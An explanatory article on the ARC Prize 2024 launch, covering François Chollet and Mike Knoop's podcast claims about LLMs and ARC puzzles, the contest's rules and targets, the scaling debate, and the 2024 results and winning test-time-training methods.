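# The ARC Prize 2024 launch: what François Chollet and Mike Knoop claimed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and how it turned out

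## The ARC puzzles and why Mike Knoop paid for a prize

ARC Prize 2024 was a public competition for software that could solve ARC, a set of small grid puzzles that people find easy but AI systems at the time mostly got wrong. François Chollet and Mike Knoop announced it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 11 June 2024. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had made the puzzles in 2019 and had earlier created Keras, a programming library for building neural networks. Knoop had co-founded Zapier, whose software lets people who cannot code automate work between thousands of programs. The two offered a little over $1 million, the largest part for the first team to solve 85% of a hidden set of puzzles and publish its method.

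Patel began *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* by asking why the following year's biggest large language model (LLM) would not simply master ARC. An LLM is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next; GPT-4o was a leading one at the time. Some of Patel's friends and past guests expected LLMs to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he argued their side for much of the conversation. Chollet uses AGI to mean a system that can learn new skills and solve unfamiliar problems efficiently, rather than one that is good at many known tasks. He built ARC to test for that ability.

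### What a task looks like

Chollet introduced the puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The name later became ARC-AGI, because other AI tests were also called ARC, and then ARC-AGI-1 once successors appeared.

A solver first sees a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each made up of an input grid and its output grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, though most are far smaller. The data files store each cell as a digit from 0 to 9, which websites display as a color. The colors have no meaning, and Knoop said in *The ARC Prize*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a person could swap the whole palette and still solve the puzzles.

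The solver then gets a test input without its output, and has to work out the rule from the pairs and build the missing grid, including its height and width. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The 2019 rules allowed three tries at each test input, and the 2024 rules allowed two.

Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
           input        output

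Pair 1     0 0 0        0 0 0
           0 0 4        0 0 0
           0 0 0        0 0 4

Pair 2     0 7 0 0      0 0 0 0
           0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
           2 0 0 0      2 7 0 0

Test       6 0 0        ?
           0 0 6
           0 0 0
```

At least two rules fit the first pair: colored cells move down one row, or they drop to the bottom. In the second pair the 7 falls two rows, so the cells must drop to the bottom. The right answer is therefore two empty rows above a row that reads 6 0 6. A solver that used the one-row rule would score zero despite getting seven of the nine cells right.

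In one task from Chollet's paper, the solver fills in the missing part of a symmetrical pattern, in another finds the shape that occurs most often, and in a third draws a diagonal line that rebounds when it hits a red obstacle. Each task has its own rule, so solving one doesn't show how to solve the next.

Chollet meant the ARC tasks to require only core knowledge, the basic ideas young children have about objects, counting, shape and simple physics. His list in *On the Measure of Intelligence* includes the ideas that an object persists when something covers part of it, that things can affect each other by touching, that a process can have a goal, and that one can add, subtract and compare quantities up to about ten. No task needs language or facts about the world. Patel doubted that the tasks drew only on such basic knowledge. He suggested that people recognize a line bouncing off a wall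 partly because they have played games like Pong. Chollet replied that bouncing and trajectories are core knowledge too, and that children pick up most of it by the age of four. He had conceded in 2019, though, that nobody knows exactly what humans start out with, or whether ARC captures it.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, their technical report on the contest, divide the 1,000 tasks into four sets:

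| Set | Tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Shows solvers the format and the core knowledge they need |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Lets researchers test their own systems; anyone can download it from GitHub, so models may have seen it in training |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | Tests commercial models; unpublished, but the models' owners can see the tasks, so they may leak |
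| Private evaluation | 100, harder | Scores the prize entries; outside systems never see it |

In 2019 Chollet described a single private set of 200 tasks. The semi-private set dates from mid-2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the organizers' page on the benchmark. Every earlier contest used the 100 private tasks. Two people who took those tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved all 100, so broken puzzles do not explain the low machine scores.

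### Scores before the launch

Chollet worried from the start that his thousand handmade tasks might overlap more than he intended, and that a program could exploit the overlap without anything he would call intelligence. He ran competitions because he expected competitors to find any such shortcut quickly.

The first ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, with $20,000 in prizes. The winner, who went by the name icecuber, solved 20% of the private set by program synthesis, which means finding a short program that turns each example input into its output, then running it on the test input. Icecuber's code searched by brute force, combining simple operations and keeping the combinations that fit the examples. On the invented task above, such a search would try "move down one row", reject it because it fails on the second pair, and continue until it reached "drop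 to the bottom". No entry that relied on deep learning, the family of methods behind LLMs, scored above 1%. OpenAI's GPT-3, an LLM from the same year, scored 0% on the public evaluation set when people gave it the tasks directly.

The 20% score makes the test look harder than it was. Chollet and colleagues also report that the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private set between them. Fairly simple search programs had therefore already solved nearly half of the hidden tasks, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to require new ideas. Knoop raised the same problem in July 2024, and hoped the remaining tasks were novel enough to point research in the right direction.

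Lab42, a Swiss nonprofit, then hosted two more contests with Chollet, both called ARCathon and each with $100,000 in prizes. According to ARC Prize's timeline, 118 teams entered in 2022 and more than 265 in 2023, when two teams tied for first place at 30%. One was MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, though the technical report gives its score at the end of the contest as 33%. Cole's team had introduced test-time training to ARC, which meant briefly retraining a language model on each task's examples before the model answered that task.

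Other accounts of the record before the launch differ by a point or two. Patel said 35% on the podcast, while ARC Prize (2024), the nonprofit that runs the contest, gave 34% in an update the day after the launch. By any of these figures, about three years of work had raised the record by some 13 to 15 points.

### How Knoop came to it

Knoop first came across ARC during the pandemic, when he heard Chollet on another podcast and read the 2019 paper. He liked its definition of intelligence, but Zapier was struggling to bring out a second product and he put ARC aside.

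In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* showed that LLMs reason better when they write out the intermediate steps. Knoop had presented the GPT-3 research to his whole company and believed he had already accounted for everything such models could do. In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, an interview two weeks after the prize's launch, he said the technology had been out for more than a year before most people realized it could do this. He was running product and engineering at Zapier, roughly half the company, but by the middle of 2022 he had left the executive team to do AI research with his co-founder Bryan. He wanted to know whether the field was on track for AGI, both for Zapier's business and out of curiosity.

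Knoop's interest in AI began with a pleasant surprise about language models, and his doubts came later. Building AI products led him to study benchmarks, and on most of them he saw models reach human level faster and faster. His examples were MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He went back to ARC expecting the same trend and found that scores had barely changed. In the Sequoia interview, he said ARC's endurance was probably the strongest empirical evidence that Chollet's ideas about intelligence were right.

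But Knoop then learned that few people knew of ARC, so it may have stayed unsolved because few strong teams were trying rather than because it was hard. When he asked friends and researchers around San Francisco, about nine in ten had heard of Chollet. Only one or two in ten knew of ARC, and perhaps half of those were thinking of a different test with the same name. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, an outside account from later that summer, also describes a small, devoted following that most people in AI ignored. Knoop said that nearly all the 2023 entrants were individuals from outside the field, with backgrounds in areas such as physics or video games.

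When Knoop asked why so few researchers worked on ARC, Chollet said it was because the puzzles were hard. Researchers flock to a benchmark after someone makes a breakthrough on it, he said, and nobody had made one on ARC. He added that the big labs had tried the puzzles, done badly and published nothing. This may well be true, but it is hard to check, and the attempts Knoop knew of were several years old and used weaker models. In June 2024, the flat scores could not show whether ARC was hard or too few people had tried it. A large prize could at least help answer that by attracting more people. Both men made a version of this argument on the podcast, saying that either someone would quickly find a hack and expose a flaw in the test, or ARC would survive and strengthen the case that progress had stalled.

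Knoop's last reason was that he thought the research world had become less likely to produce new ideas, because the leading labs had stopped publishing. He complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper gave no technical detail, and neither did Google's account of how Gemini handled very long inputs. He contrasted this with the years from 2014, when researchers at Google, OpenAI and a university lab built on each other's open papers and arrived at the modern language model. He thought investment also discouraged new ideas. On The Cognitive Revolution, he roughly estimated that investors had put $20 billion into language-model startups in 2023 and perhaps a couple of hundred million into companies trying new approaches. He called that 20 to 1, but on those figures it is closer to 100 to 1.

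Knoop thought a prize was the right way to address this shortage of ideas. He told Sequoia Capital that prizes work only in a narrow range of cases, when progress needs a new idea, one person or a small team could come up with it, and others can quickly check the result and build on it. He believed ARC met all these conditions, and he expected the breakthrough to come from an outsider.

Knoop had meanwhile been trying to beat the puzzles on nights and weekends, and early in 2024 he flew out to show Chollet his ideas. To run the contest, he recruited Greg Kamradt, who had once interviewed him about Zapier's use of AI. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition*, Kamradt remembers the pitch as "We gotta blow this up." The model for the contest was the Vesuvius Challenge, in which Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had offered money for reading scrolls buried at Herculaneum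 by the eruption of Vesuvius. Knoop put $1 million of his own money into the prize pool.

### Too small, or beside the point

The day after the launch, Knoop answered two complaints about the prize's worth. One, which many people made, was that $1 million is tiny beside what AGI would be worth to whoever found it. Knoop did not dispute this, but said the money was meant to attract attention and that a small sum can attract a lot of it. The first day's turnout partly supports him, since ARC Prize counted 700 entrants on Kaggle, compared with a few hundred teams in the entire 2023 contest.

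Attention would not stop a winner from keeping the method secret, though. Only people who released their code could collect the prize, and a company might pay far more for it. Some founders were soon joking on Twitter about $10 million salaries for anyone who brought them a solution and told nobody else. Knoop answered that the prize would stay open until somebody published a reproducible method, and that news of a private success would spur everyone else to match it. But a private success could spur others only if the winner announced the score.

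Other critics thought beating ARC would make no difference, because AI researchers had already mastered chess, go and poker, and little of practical use had followed directly. Knoop granted that solving ARC would not amount to AGI, but maintained that any AGI would have to be able to do it. He compared a solution to the discovery of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, which others then had to scale up. Businesses hesitated to let AI work unsupervised because it made things up and gave inconsistent results, and Knoop promised that a solution to ARC would, at a minimum, fix those problems.

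The promise goes well beyond the evidence he had. A program that wins at 85% still gets 15 puzzles in 100 wrong, and solving colored grids exactly doesn't guarantee that it would handle a customer's invoices correctly. Chollet had been more careful in 2019, when he wrote that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test. He called his own hopes for a solver "highly speculative" and recalled that the AI pioneer Allen Newell had once expected progress in chess to bring broad cognitive abilities.

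## Chollet's argument that scaling language models would not solve ARC

Patel's opening question, why a bigger model would not simply master ARC, ran through the whole conversation. Chollet answered it piecemeal, but his replies to Patel fit together into one argument:

1. Every ARC task has its own rule, so a solver has to make a new program for it on the spot.
2. Training stores a great many small programs in an LLM's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In normal use the weights then stay frozen, and the model can only fetch a stored program and apply it to new inputs.
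3. More data and more parameters (that is, more weights) enlarge the store. The model gains skill, but no ability to make new programs.
4. Scaling alone will therefore not solve ARC.

Chollet uses "program" to mean any procedure that turns an input into an output, including one that a neural network carries out without writing code.

The third step depends on his distinction between skill and intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a particular task, while intelligence is how quickly, and from how little data, it masters a task nobody prepared it for. Chollet thought a system could reach any level of skill without intelligence, as long as someone could describe the problem and its solution precisely in advance. Insects can survive on behavior hard-coded in their genes, but people can't, because their world keeps changing. He compared intelligence to finding a route across a strategy-game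 map partly covered by fog. A player with a complete, unchanging map could memorize every route instead.

Patel tested the distinction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models were scoring about 95%. He read out a problem about a class of 30 students in which a fifth are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11, and the task is to find how many are some other age. Patel argued that solving it took reasoning. Chollet called GSM8K a memorization benchmark. He said the model recognizes the type of problem, puts the new numbers into a stored template and runs it. He was willing to call this reasoning, but said that building a new program out of pieces of old ones was much harder.

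Patel later pointed out that the company Scale AI had written new questions in the style of GSM8K, and that the leading Claude and GPT models did as well on them as on the originals. This is good evidence that those models had not memorized the answers. It doesn't refute Chollet's claim that they had memorized templates, because the same templates would also work on new questions of the same type.

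### The Caesar cipher

Chollet's clearest example of a stored template was the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". He said LLMs could manage a shift of three or five, because those are common in online examples, but would fail at nine. A model that had the general algorithm would do equally well with any shift.

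*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, mostly supported him. It found that models had negligible accuracy except at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in online text. This was the pattern Chollet described, although 5 was not among those shifts.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% across all 25 shifts when the prompt showed it how to decode letter by letter. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent puzzle that used numbers instead of letters. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew and rose again from 20 to 25, as one would expect if it counted through the alphabet in whichever direction was shorter and sometimes slipped. Accuracy also spiked at 13, which suggests memorization. The researchers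 concluded that GPT-4 was both memorizing and reasoning, with errors. A solver that counts letters and sometimes slips will find a shift of nine harder than a shift of three even if it has the general method. Patel had similarly replied on the podcast that the same was true of humans.

Later models do much better on unusual Caesar cipher shifts, though unevenly. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o on English words in December 2024. It scored 82% at a shift of three, 40% at six and 34% at nine. The score at nine is the average of 68% for decoding, where GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings, and 0% for encoding, where it failed because it gave only an answer. On nonsense words it scored 20% or less at all three shifts.

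OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version on shift ciphers. It did about as well with a shift of 12, which is rare, as with a shift of 13 when the decoded text was likely English, but did worse with 12 when the text was less likely. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) reported that OpenAI's o3-mini averaged between 94% and 98% across all shifts from 1 to 25, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 44% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their tests used only common letter strings, which are easier to decode.

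So the claim that models fail at nine is out of date. The o3-mini score does not refute the argument about scale, because OpenAI had added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning that ends in a right answer. GPT-4o's score is a bigger problem for Chollet's argument, because GPT-4o is an ordinary LLM.

All these tests told the model the rule, whereas an ARC solver has to find it. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models three pairs of plain and encoded text and asked them to decode a fourth message. The nine ciphers included some invented for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 45%, and o1 got 41%. Answers had to match exactly and the passages averaged 134 characters, so some failures may have been copying slips rather than failures to find the rule. Even so, the gap suggests that finding a rule was still much harder for the models of that time than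 applying one.

### Patel's objections

Chollet blamed the low scores on the novelty of each task. Patel suggested that the models might instead have trouble perceiving the puzzles, since people have an evolved sense of space, while an LLM gets each grid as a string of digits that would baffle a person too. He said models trained on images from the start might do far better. Chollet said the next few months would probably settle the question, but he doubted that perception was the problem. He argued that the grids are small and use only ten symbols, and that an LLM trained on some ARC tasks could solve slight variations of them, so it could evidently read a grid and carry out a rule.

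Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, soon found some support for each man. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he reported that GPT-4o could not read the colors from images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and was quite bad even at 8 by 8. But he thought a smart person who had time and only the text version of the grids would do much better than GPT-4o.

**Gemini 1.5 seemed to learn a language from its prompt.** Patel used this as his main evidence that models do more than retrieve memorized patterns. Google's researchers had given the model a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and it could then translate the language. Chollet replied that a model able to learn like that would do very well on ARC, where each puzzle is far simpler. When pressed, he said he assumed that Gemini had found the template it needed in its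 training data.

That is a guess, and he did not say what the template was. But Patel had no explanation for why a model that could learn a grammar couldn't work out a rule about colored squares. The essay *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* agrees with Chollet on most points but is undecided about who won this exchange.

**Neural networks sometimes learn a general method after memorizing examples.** In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, begins to get new ones right. Patel's example was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He argued against the idea that scaling only adds stored programs, saying that bigger models would find methods that cover many skills and eventually reach general intelligence.

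Chollet explained grokking as compression. The shortest program that fits the data tends to generalize best, and a model with limited capacity has to build new programs out of parts it already has. He agreed that this gives LLMs some real ability to generalize, but said it only works close to the training data because the model is still a big curve fitted to that data.

With this reply, Chollet made "only fetches" a matter of degree, which can't by itself show that ARC is out of reach, especially since he describes the programs that solve it as extremely simple. When Patel suggested that a model's middle layers might already be combining small programs into new ones, Chollet said "Possibly. Why not?" He then pointed to the models' low scores, arguing that they would be solving ARC if they could do that. The low scores that his theory explained were also his main evidence for it, so his case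 would weaken if scores rose.

Some people do badly on puzzles like these, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Patel thought LLMs might sit low on the same scale and move up it as they got larger. He noted that they had under a trillion parameters, while a human brain has perhaps 10 to 30 trillion connections. Chollet answered that differences in human intelligence are mostly genetic, so no amount of training data would turn an average person into Einstein. He concluded that a better architecture was needed. But genes also affect brain size, as Patel hinted when he mentioned its correlation with intelligence, so Chollet's reply is evidence against adding data but doesn't rule out adding parameters.

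Jack Cole's model, with only 240 million parameters, had already scored about 35% on ARC, and Patel asked whether much larger models would soon solve it. Chollet replied that Cole's team had trained the model on millions of generated ARC-like tasks, whereas a child attempts the puzzles without such practice. He added that the team also used test-time training, without which the model would score 1 or 2%.

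The second answer is strong because a tiny model that could adapt did far better than a frozen one, which suggests that lack of size was not the problem. Patel replied that Cole needed so much artificial data only because the contest's hardware forced him to use a small model. Cole's result does narrow Chollet's claim, though, to frozen LLMs that answer from a prompt. Chollet called Cole's retraining a form of program synthesis. Cole's team later defended neural networks in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), but agreed with critics that the best models at the time were overfit to popular datasets.

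### Does learning from a prompt count?

Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o, which came shortly after the podcast, led him to a further objection. His method had the model write thousands of Python programs for each task and kept those that fit the examples. Greenblatt argued that anyone who accepted his score of 50% on public tasks had to give up one of these claims:

- A score like that requires at least a little learning on each problem.
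- Choosing among about 6,000 candidate programs is not learning in the usual sense.
- Current LLMs never learn while they are in use.

He rejected the last of these claims. If GPT-4o had been writing Python at random, 6,000 tries would have failed, so the examples in the prompt must have guided it close to the right program. He called this real learning, though much weaker than a person's. He granted that a brute-force search might solve ARC without any interesting learning, but thought this was much less of a concern for his method. The argument could also fail if much of GPT-4o's score came from seeing the public tasks in training, which he considered very unlikely.

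One answer is that a prompt changes none of the model's weights. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast* concludes from this that an LLM in some fundamental sense never learns once training ends. That is a fair point about the word "learning", but it does little to support Chollet's argument, because an ARC solver has to adapt only for the length of one task and can forget everything afterwards.

Chollet could better defend his argument by giving up the claim about choosing among programs. On the podcast, he described trying programs until one fits as a form of machine learning. By that definition, GPT-4o and the search had learned together, even if GPT-4o alone had not. But that doesn't explain why so few tries were enough. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o was adapting its guesses to the examples, which "fetching" doesn't describe well.

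### A search guided by deep learning

Chollet's own proposal also combined a neural network with a program search, which he told Patel have opposite strengths. Training a neural network uses computing power efficiently, because the errors can be used to work out how to adjust the weights, but it needs a lot of data. A program search can find a rule that generalizes from one or two examples, but the number of programs to try quickly becomes enormous.

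Searches on ARC typically used 100 to 200 basic operations. With 150 operations, there are 150⁵, or about 76 billion, possible chains of five. If a neural network could narrow each step to the five most likely operations and always kept the right one among them, the search would have only 5⁵, or 3,125, chains to try.

Chollet's design is a search over programs, guided by neural networks. One network suggests the next operation, and another judges whether the unfinished program looks promising or the search should back up. Neural networks could also supply common-sense knowledge and some of the building blocks. He compared this to playing chess or proving a theorem, where a person has a feel for the shape of the answer and then works through the steps. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* also draws on chess, arguing that strong human players search little because they understand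 the position, so solving ARC mainly by brute search would be disappointing.

Chollet saw the existing methods as two extremes and expected the winning approach to fall somewhere between them. Hand-built searches combined a few operations in long chains, while Cole's model held millions of learned building blocks but combined them only in short chains.

Patel said his optimistic friends also doubted that scaling alone would be enough. They expected to add reinforcement learning on reasoning traces that ended in correct answers, and to use more computation while the model worked on a problem. They thought this was relatively straightforward and would arrive within a couple of years, because the scaled-up model already held the knowledge it needed. Chollet said that time would tell, but his intuition was that scaling up the memory was easy and the reasoning system was the "very hard and unobvious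 part".

The two sides disagreed less than the argument about scaling suggests. Both thought LLMs needed something more, but they differed over how hard it would be to add. Three months later, OpenAI released its first o1 models, trained with reinforcement learning much as the optimists had described. ARC Prize noted that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose linearly as computing grew exponentially, and compared this to Greenblatt's results from sampling more programs.

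### What Chollet committed himself to

Several of his statements to Patel can be checked, and the hedges matter.

| Statement | How firmly Chollet put it | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM will score 80% on ARC within a year | "Pretty skeptical" that one would, but "maybe it could happen" | June 2025 |
| An LLM that scored 80% would show that LLMs are on track for AGI | "Quite possibly, yes", if its training did not try to anticipate the test | When one does |
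| A high score earned by training on millions of similar puzzles is still memorization | No hedge | When the training data is known |
| A solution built on core knowledge would be a huge milestone toward AGI | "Probably", though not necessarily AGI itself | When one appears |
| The winners will merge deep learning with program search | No hedge | As teams publish their methods |
| There will be more software engineers in five years | No hedge | June 2029 |

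Chollet's forecast about the number of software engineers is not yet due, and it will be a weak test of his theory whether or not it comes true. He made it because he thought programmers constantly face new problems, but he also told Patel that memorization could automate almost anything that doesn't change, potentially including many jobs. The number of engineers also depends on demand for software.

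Chollet said he would change his mind mainly if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new relative to its training data. Such cases mattered more to him than a score on ARC, and he said he would take them seriously from any kind of AI.

### Whether the exception makes the claim untestable

Chollet did not credit models for solving puzzles similar to those they had trained on, which could make his theory impossible to disprove. He never said how similar the puzzles had to be, or how many a model had to train on, before its success stopped counting. The public ARC tasks were on GitHub, and he was certain that the big models had trained on them. A low score would then confirm the theory, while a high one could always be attributed to memory. He reasoned the same way about Gemini and Kalamang, assuming a template that nobody had found. Patel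 asked what good intelligence was if brute force could replace it on every task that supposedly required it. Chollet answered that brute force works only in a world that doesn't change, a claim that is hard to test with a fixed set of puzzles.

*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast* defends this way of arguing by citing the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that researchers may protect a core theory by giving up a supporting assumption. When models do well on academic exams but badly on ARC, skeptics can keep the view that scaling will not reach AGI and drop the assumption that exams measure progress toward it. This is reasonable as long as some result would still count against their view of scaling.

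In Chollet's favor, he stated the exception before the results came in, and it is sound. A good exam score is weaker evidence of ability if the student practiced on the same questions. Researchers who know what a model was trained on can also test the exception. They can remove similar puzzles from the training data and see how far the score falls, or they can write new puzzles. Chollet told listeners to make private puzzles that are easy for people and as original as possible, then try them on GPT-4 or GPT-5.

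Chollet also did not invoke the exception when OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024. He noted that OpenAI had trained it on the public training set, but still wrote, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), that it showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". This was consistent with what he had told Patel, because the public set has only four hundred tasks and he had warned about millions.

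The claim could be proven wrong, but it is hard for outsiders to do so while companies keep their training data secret. It would have been a much better prediction with a limit, agreed in advance, on how many ARC-like puzzles a model could train on and still have its score count.

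## The 85% target, the compute limits and what the competition reached

The contest's Grand Prize would go to the first open-source entry to solve 85% of the private evaluation set. On the podcast, 85% was described as the average person's score. Knoop withdrew that claim a day later in ARC Prize's update on the launch, after someone named Max pointed out the mistake. Researchers had tested people only on the public training tasks, which are easier than the private evaluation tasks. In *Fast and Flexible* (2021), Johnson, Vong and colleagues tested people on 40 training tasks, and the average participant solved 84%.

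Knoop kept the target but called it "somewhat arbitrary". The organizers had considered going as high as 95 or 100%. They chose 85% partly because of the published human scores, and partly because it seemed high enough to count ARC as solved while allowing for some faulty tasks. He added that humans can solve 100% of the tasks, since people had checked them all by hand. This means each task can be solved by somebody, not that one person can solve them all.

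LeGris, Vong and colleagues later measured human performance on a much larger scale in *H-ARC* (2024). They recruited 1,729 people online and gave each a handful of the 800 public tasks, with three tries per task. Participants averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation set. Some people quit partway through, so the researchers put the true average on the evaluation set between 56% and 69%. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person.

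The prize target was therefore about 20 points above the average participant's score on the harder public tasks, and more than 10 points below the scores of the two people who had taken the private set. The 64% average could understate what an average person can do, because the paid online volunteers may not have tried very hard.

### What an entry could use

Contestants submitted programs to Kaggle, which ran them on one P100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) from 2016. Each program had 12 hours to attempt 100 tasks, an average of 7.2 minutes per task, and the computing was worth about $10 in total. The previous contest had allowed five hours on a weaker GPU, and its best entry used the full five hours. Programs had no internet access, so they could not call GPT-4o or Claude, which run on their owners' servers. Teams could upload models with publicly available weights, and winners had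 to publish their code.

These limits drew more complaints than anything else about the contest, according to Knoop's update. His main defense was that Chollet defines intelligence as acquiring new skills efficiently, and that without a limit someone could win by brute-force search, which is not how people reason. Knoop also said that Kaggle's computers cost money, that the contest had to start somewhere, and that he expected to raise the limits over time. The internet ban was meant to prevent cheating and keep the hidden tasks secret.

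The point about brute force is sound, but Chollet's definition doesn't really support the compute limit. The passage Knoop quoted from *On the Measure of Intelligence* is about doing well with little experience and little built-in knowledge, and it doesn't mention computing time. The contest capped only the computing a program used during the test. Before that, a team could train its model for as long as it liked, on as many artificial puzzles as it could generate. The limit therefore excluded a program that took an hour to learn each puzzle's rule from three examples alone, even though it allowed a model trained on millions of puzzles.

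The rules had a bigger drawback for the argument between Chollet and Patel, because they excluded the models in dispute. A P100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model of around eight billion parameters but far too little for the largest ones. If nobody won, the result would be evidence about small open models running on $10 of computing, but it would show hardly anything about GPT-4o or its successors. ARC Prize partly conceded the point by opening the public leaderboard, which accepted closed models but offered no prizes.

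### The prize money

The Grand Prize was $500,000 when the contest opened, according to *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. Knoop promised on the podcast to "up the prize" if ARC survived another three months, which meant until 11 September. The ARC Prize blog index lists a 17 September post titled "ARC Prize Survives 3 Months". A version of the ARC Prize (2024) homepage from that fall, with a notice dated 19 September, shows a Grand Prize of $600,000.

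Knoop seems to have kept his promise, though perhaps without adding much money. The amounts on that homepage, including funds for events and for improving the benchmark, total $1,025,000. The organizers had offered a little over $1 million from the start, so the extra $100,000 probably came from elsewhere in the same pool.

### The 2024 results

The contest closed on 10 November. ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners on 6 December and reported 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. Nobody had reached 85%, and the Grand Prize went unclaimed.

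| Team | Score on the private set | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | None, because it did not publish its code |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI, Jack Cole's team, had passed 40% in July and was leading with 48% in the fall. ARC Prize (2024) had reminded teams that they had until 24 November to publish their code, but MindsAI chose not to. Because its score was far below 85%, it gave up only the $25,000 first-place prize. Critics had warned at the launch that a winner might prefer secrecy to the prize, and this was a small example. ARC Prize admitted that its rules suited well-funded startups badly. It knew of at least seven that had changed their plans to work on ARC.

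In June it was unclear whether ARC had remained unsolved because it was hard or because few people had tried it, and the results help answer that. The record rose from 33% to 55.5% in five months, after gaining only about 13 points in the previous three years, so lack of attention probably explains a good part of the earlier slow progress. But the 2024 teams also had more computing time and better open models to start from, so increased effort can't explain all of the improvement.

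ARC Prize drew the opposite conclusion, writing that because ARC had gone unsolved through five months of scrutiny, there was strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". That goes too far, because the contest showed only that nobody had entered a solution that ran on $10 of computing, not what was possible with a larger budget.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open had expected a slightly higher winning score. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) asked the public to predict the first-prize winner's result. When the question closed on 11 November, the 45 participants together gave a 94% chance to a score of at least 55% but less than 70%. They gave a 2% chance to the range below that, where the winning score fell.

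The forecasters probably missed because of the open-source rule. MindsAI's 55.5% was just inside the range they favored, but the first prize went to the ARChitects at 53.5%. The forecasters seem to have predicted the top score well but overlooked the possibility that the leader would not qualify. They gave only a 1% chance to a score of 85% or more.

### How test-time training works

The two leading teams both relied on test-time training, the brief retraining on each task's examples that Cole's team had brought to ARC. The details differ from team to team, but the method goes roughly like this:

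1. **Prepare a model.** Before the contest, the team takes an open LLM and trains it on the public ARC tasks and many artificial ones. The model learns to read grids and becomes familiar with common kinds of rules.
2. **Turn the examples into practice problems.** For a hidden task, the program covers up the output of one demonstration pair and treats that pair as the test. The model has to predict the covered grid from the remaining pairs. A task with three pairs gives three practice problems, and the program knows the right answer to each.
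3. **Make more of them.** The program rotates and reflects all the grids in a problem together, which gives eight versions, and then swaps colors or reorders the pairs to make many more.
4. **Retrain briefly.** The model attempts the practice problems, and the program adjusts its weights to make the right answers more likely. To save time and memory, it usually leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.
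5. **Answer from several angles.** The retrained model solves the real test input in several rotated and recolored versions. The program undoes each change, compares the resulting grids and submits the two with the most support.

The invented task from earlier, in which colored cells drop to the bottom of the grid, shows why the second step helps. Suppose the program covers the output of the second pair. The first pair alone fits both "move down one row" and "drop to the bottom". If the model applies the one-row rule, it gets the covered grid wrong, and the correction adjusts its weights to favor dropping to the bottom. When the program turns the grids upside down, the rule becomes "rise to the top", which gives the model another practice problem from the same task.

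Akyürek and colleagues measured how much the retraining adds in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), which won second prize for papers. Among models that had all been through the first stage of training, accuracy was up to six times higher with retraining on each task than without it. Their eight-billion-parameter model reached 53% on the public evaluation set. The model may have seen public tasks in its original training, which could have raised that score. The comparison is more informative because the models would have had that advantage with or without the retraining.

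The ARChitects (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann) put much of their effort into the last step of their entry, which they described in *The LLM ARChitect* (2024). An LLM usually writes an answer by picking each symbol partly at random. Their program instead followed every possible continuation and dropped a branch once its total probability fell below a threshold, which left a short list of plausible grids. It then had the model rate each grid in many rotated and recolored versions of the task, because the right answer is more likely than a wrong one to rate well in all of them.

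Test-time training fits Chollet's claim that a model with frozen weights can't adapt to a new rule. But the teams changed little. They kept the ordinary LLM design and training method, and moved some of the training to test time. The gains also depended on first training the model on many similar puzzles, and Chollet had told Patel that a high score achieved that way was still memorization.

### Why teams added program synthesis

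The ARChitects' model predicted the output grid directly. Several other strong systems combined direct prediction with program synthesis, because each method solved tasks that the other missed.

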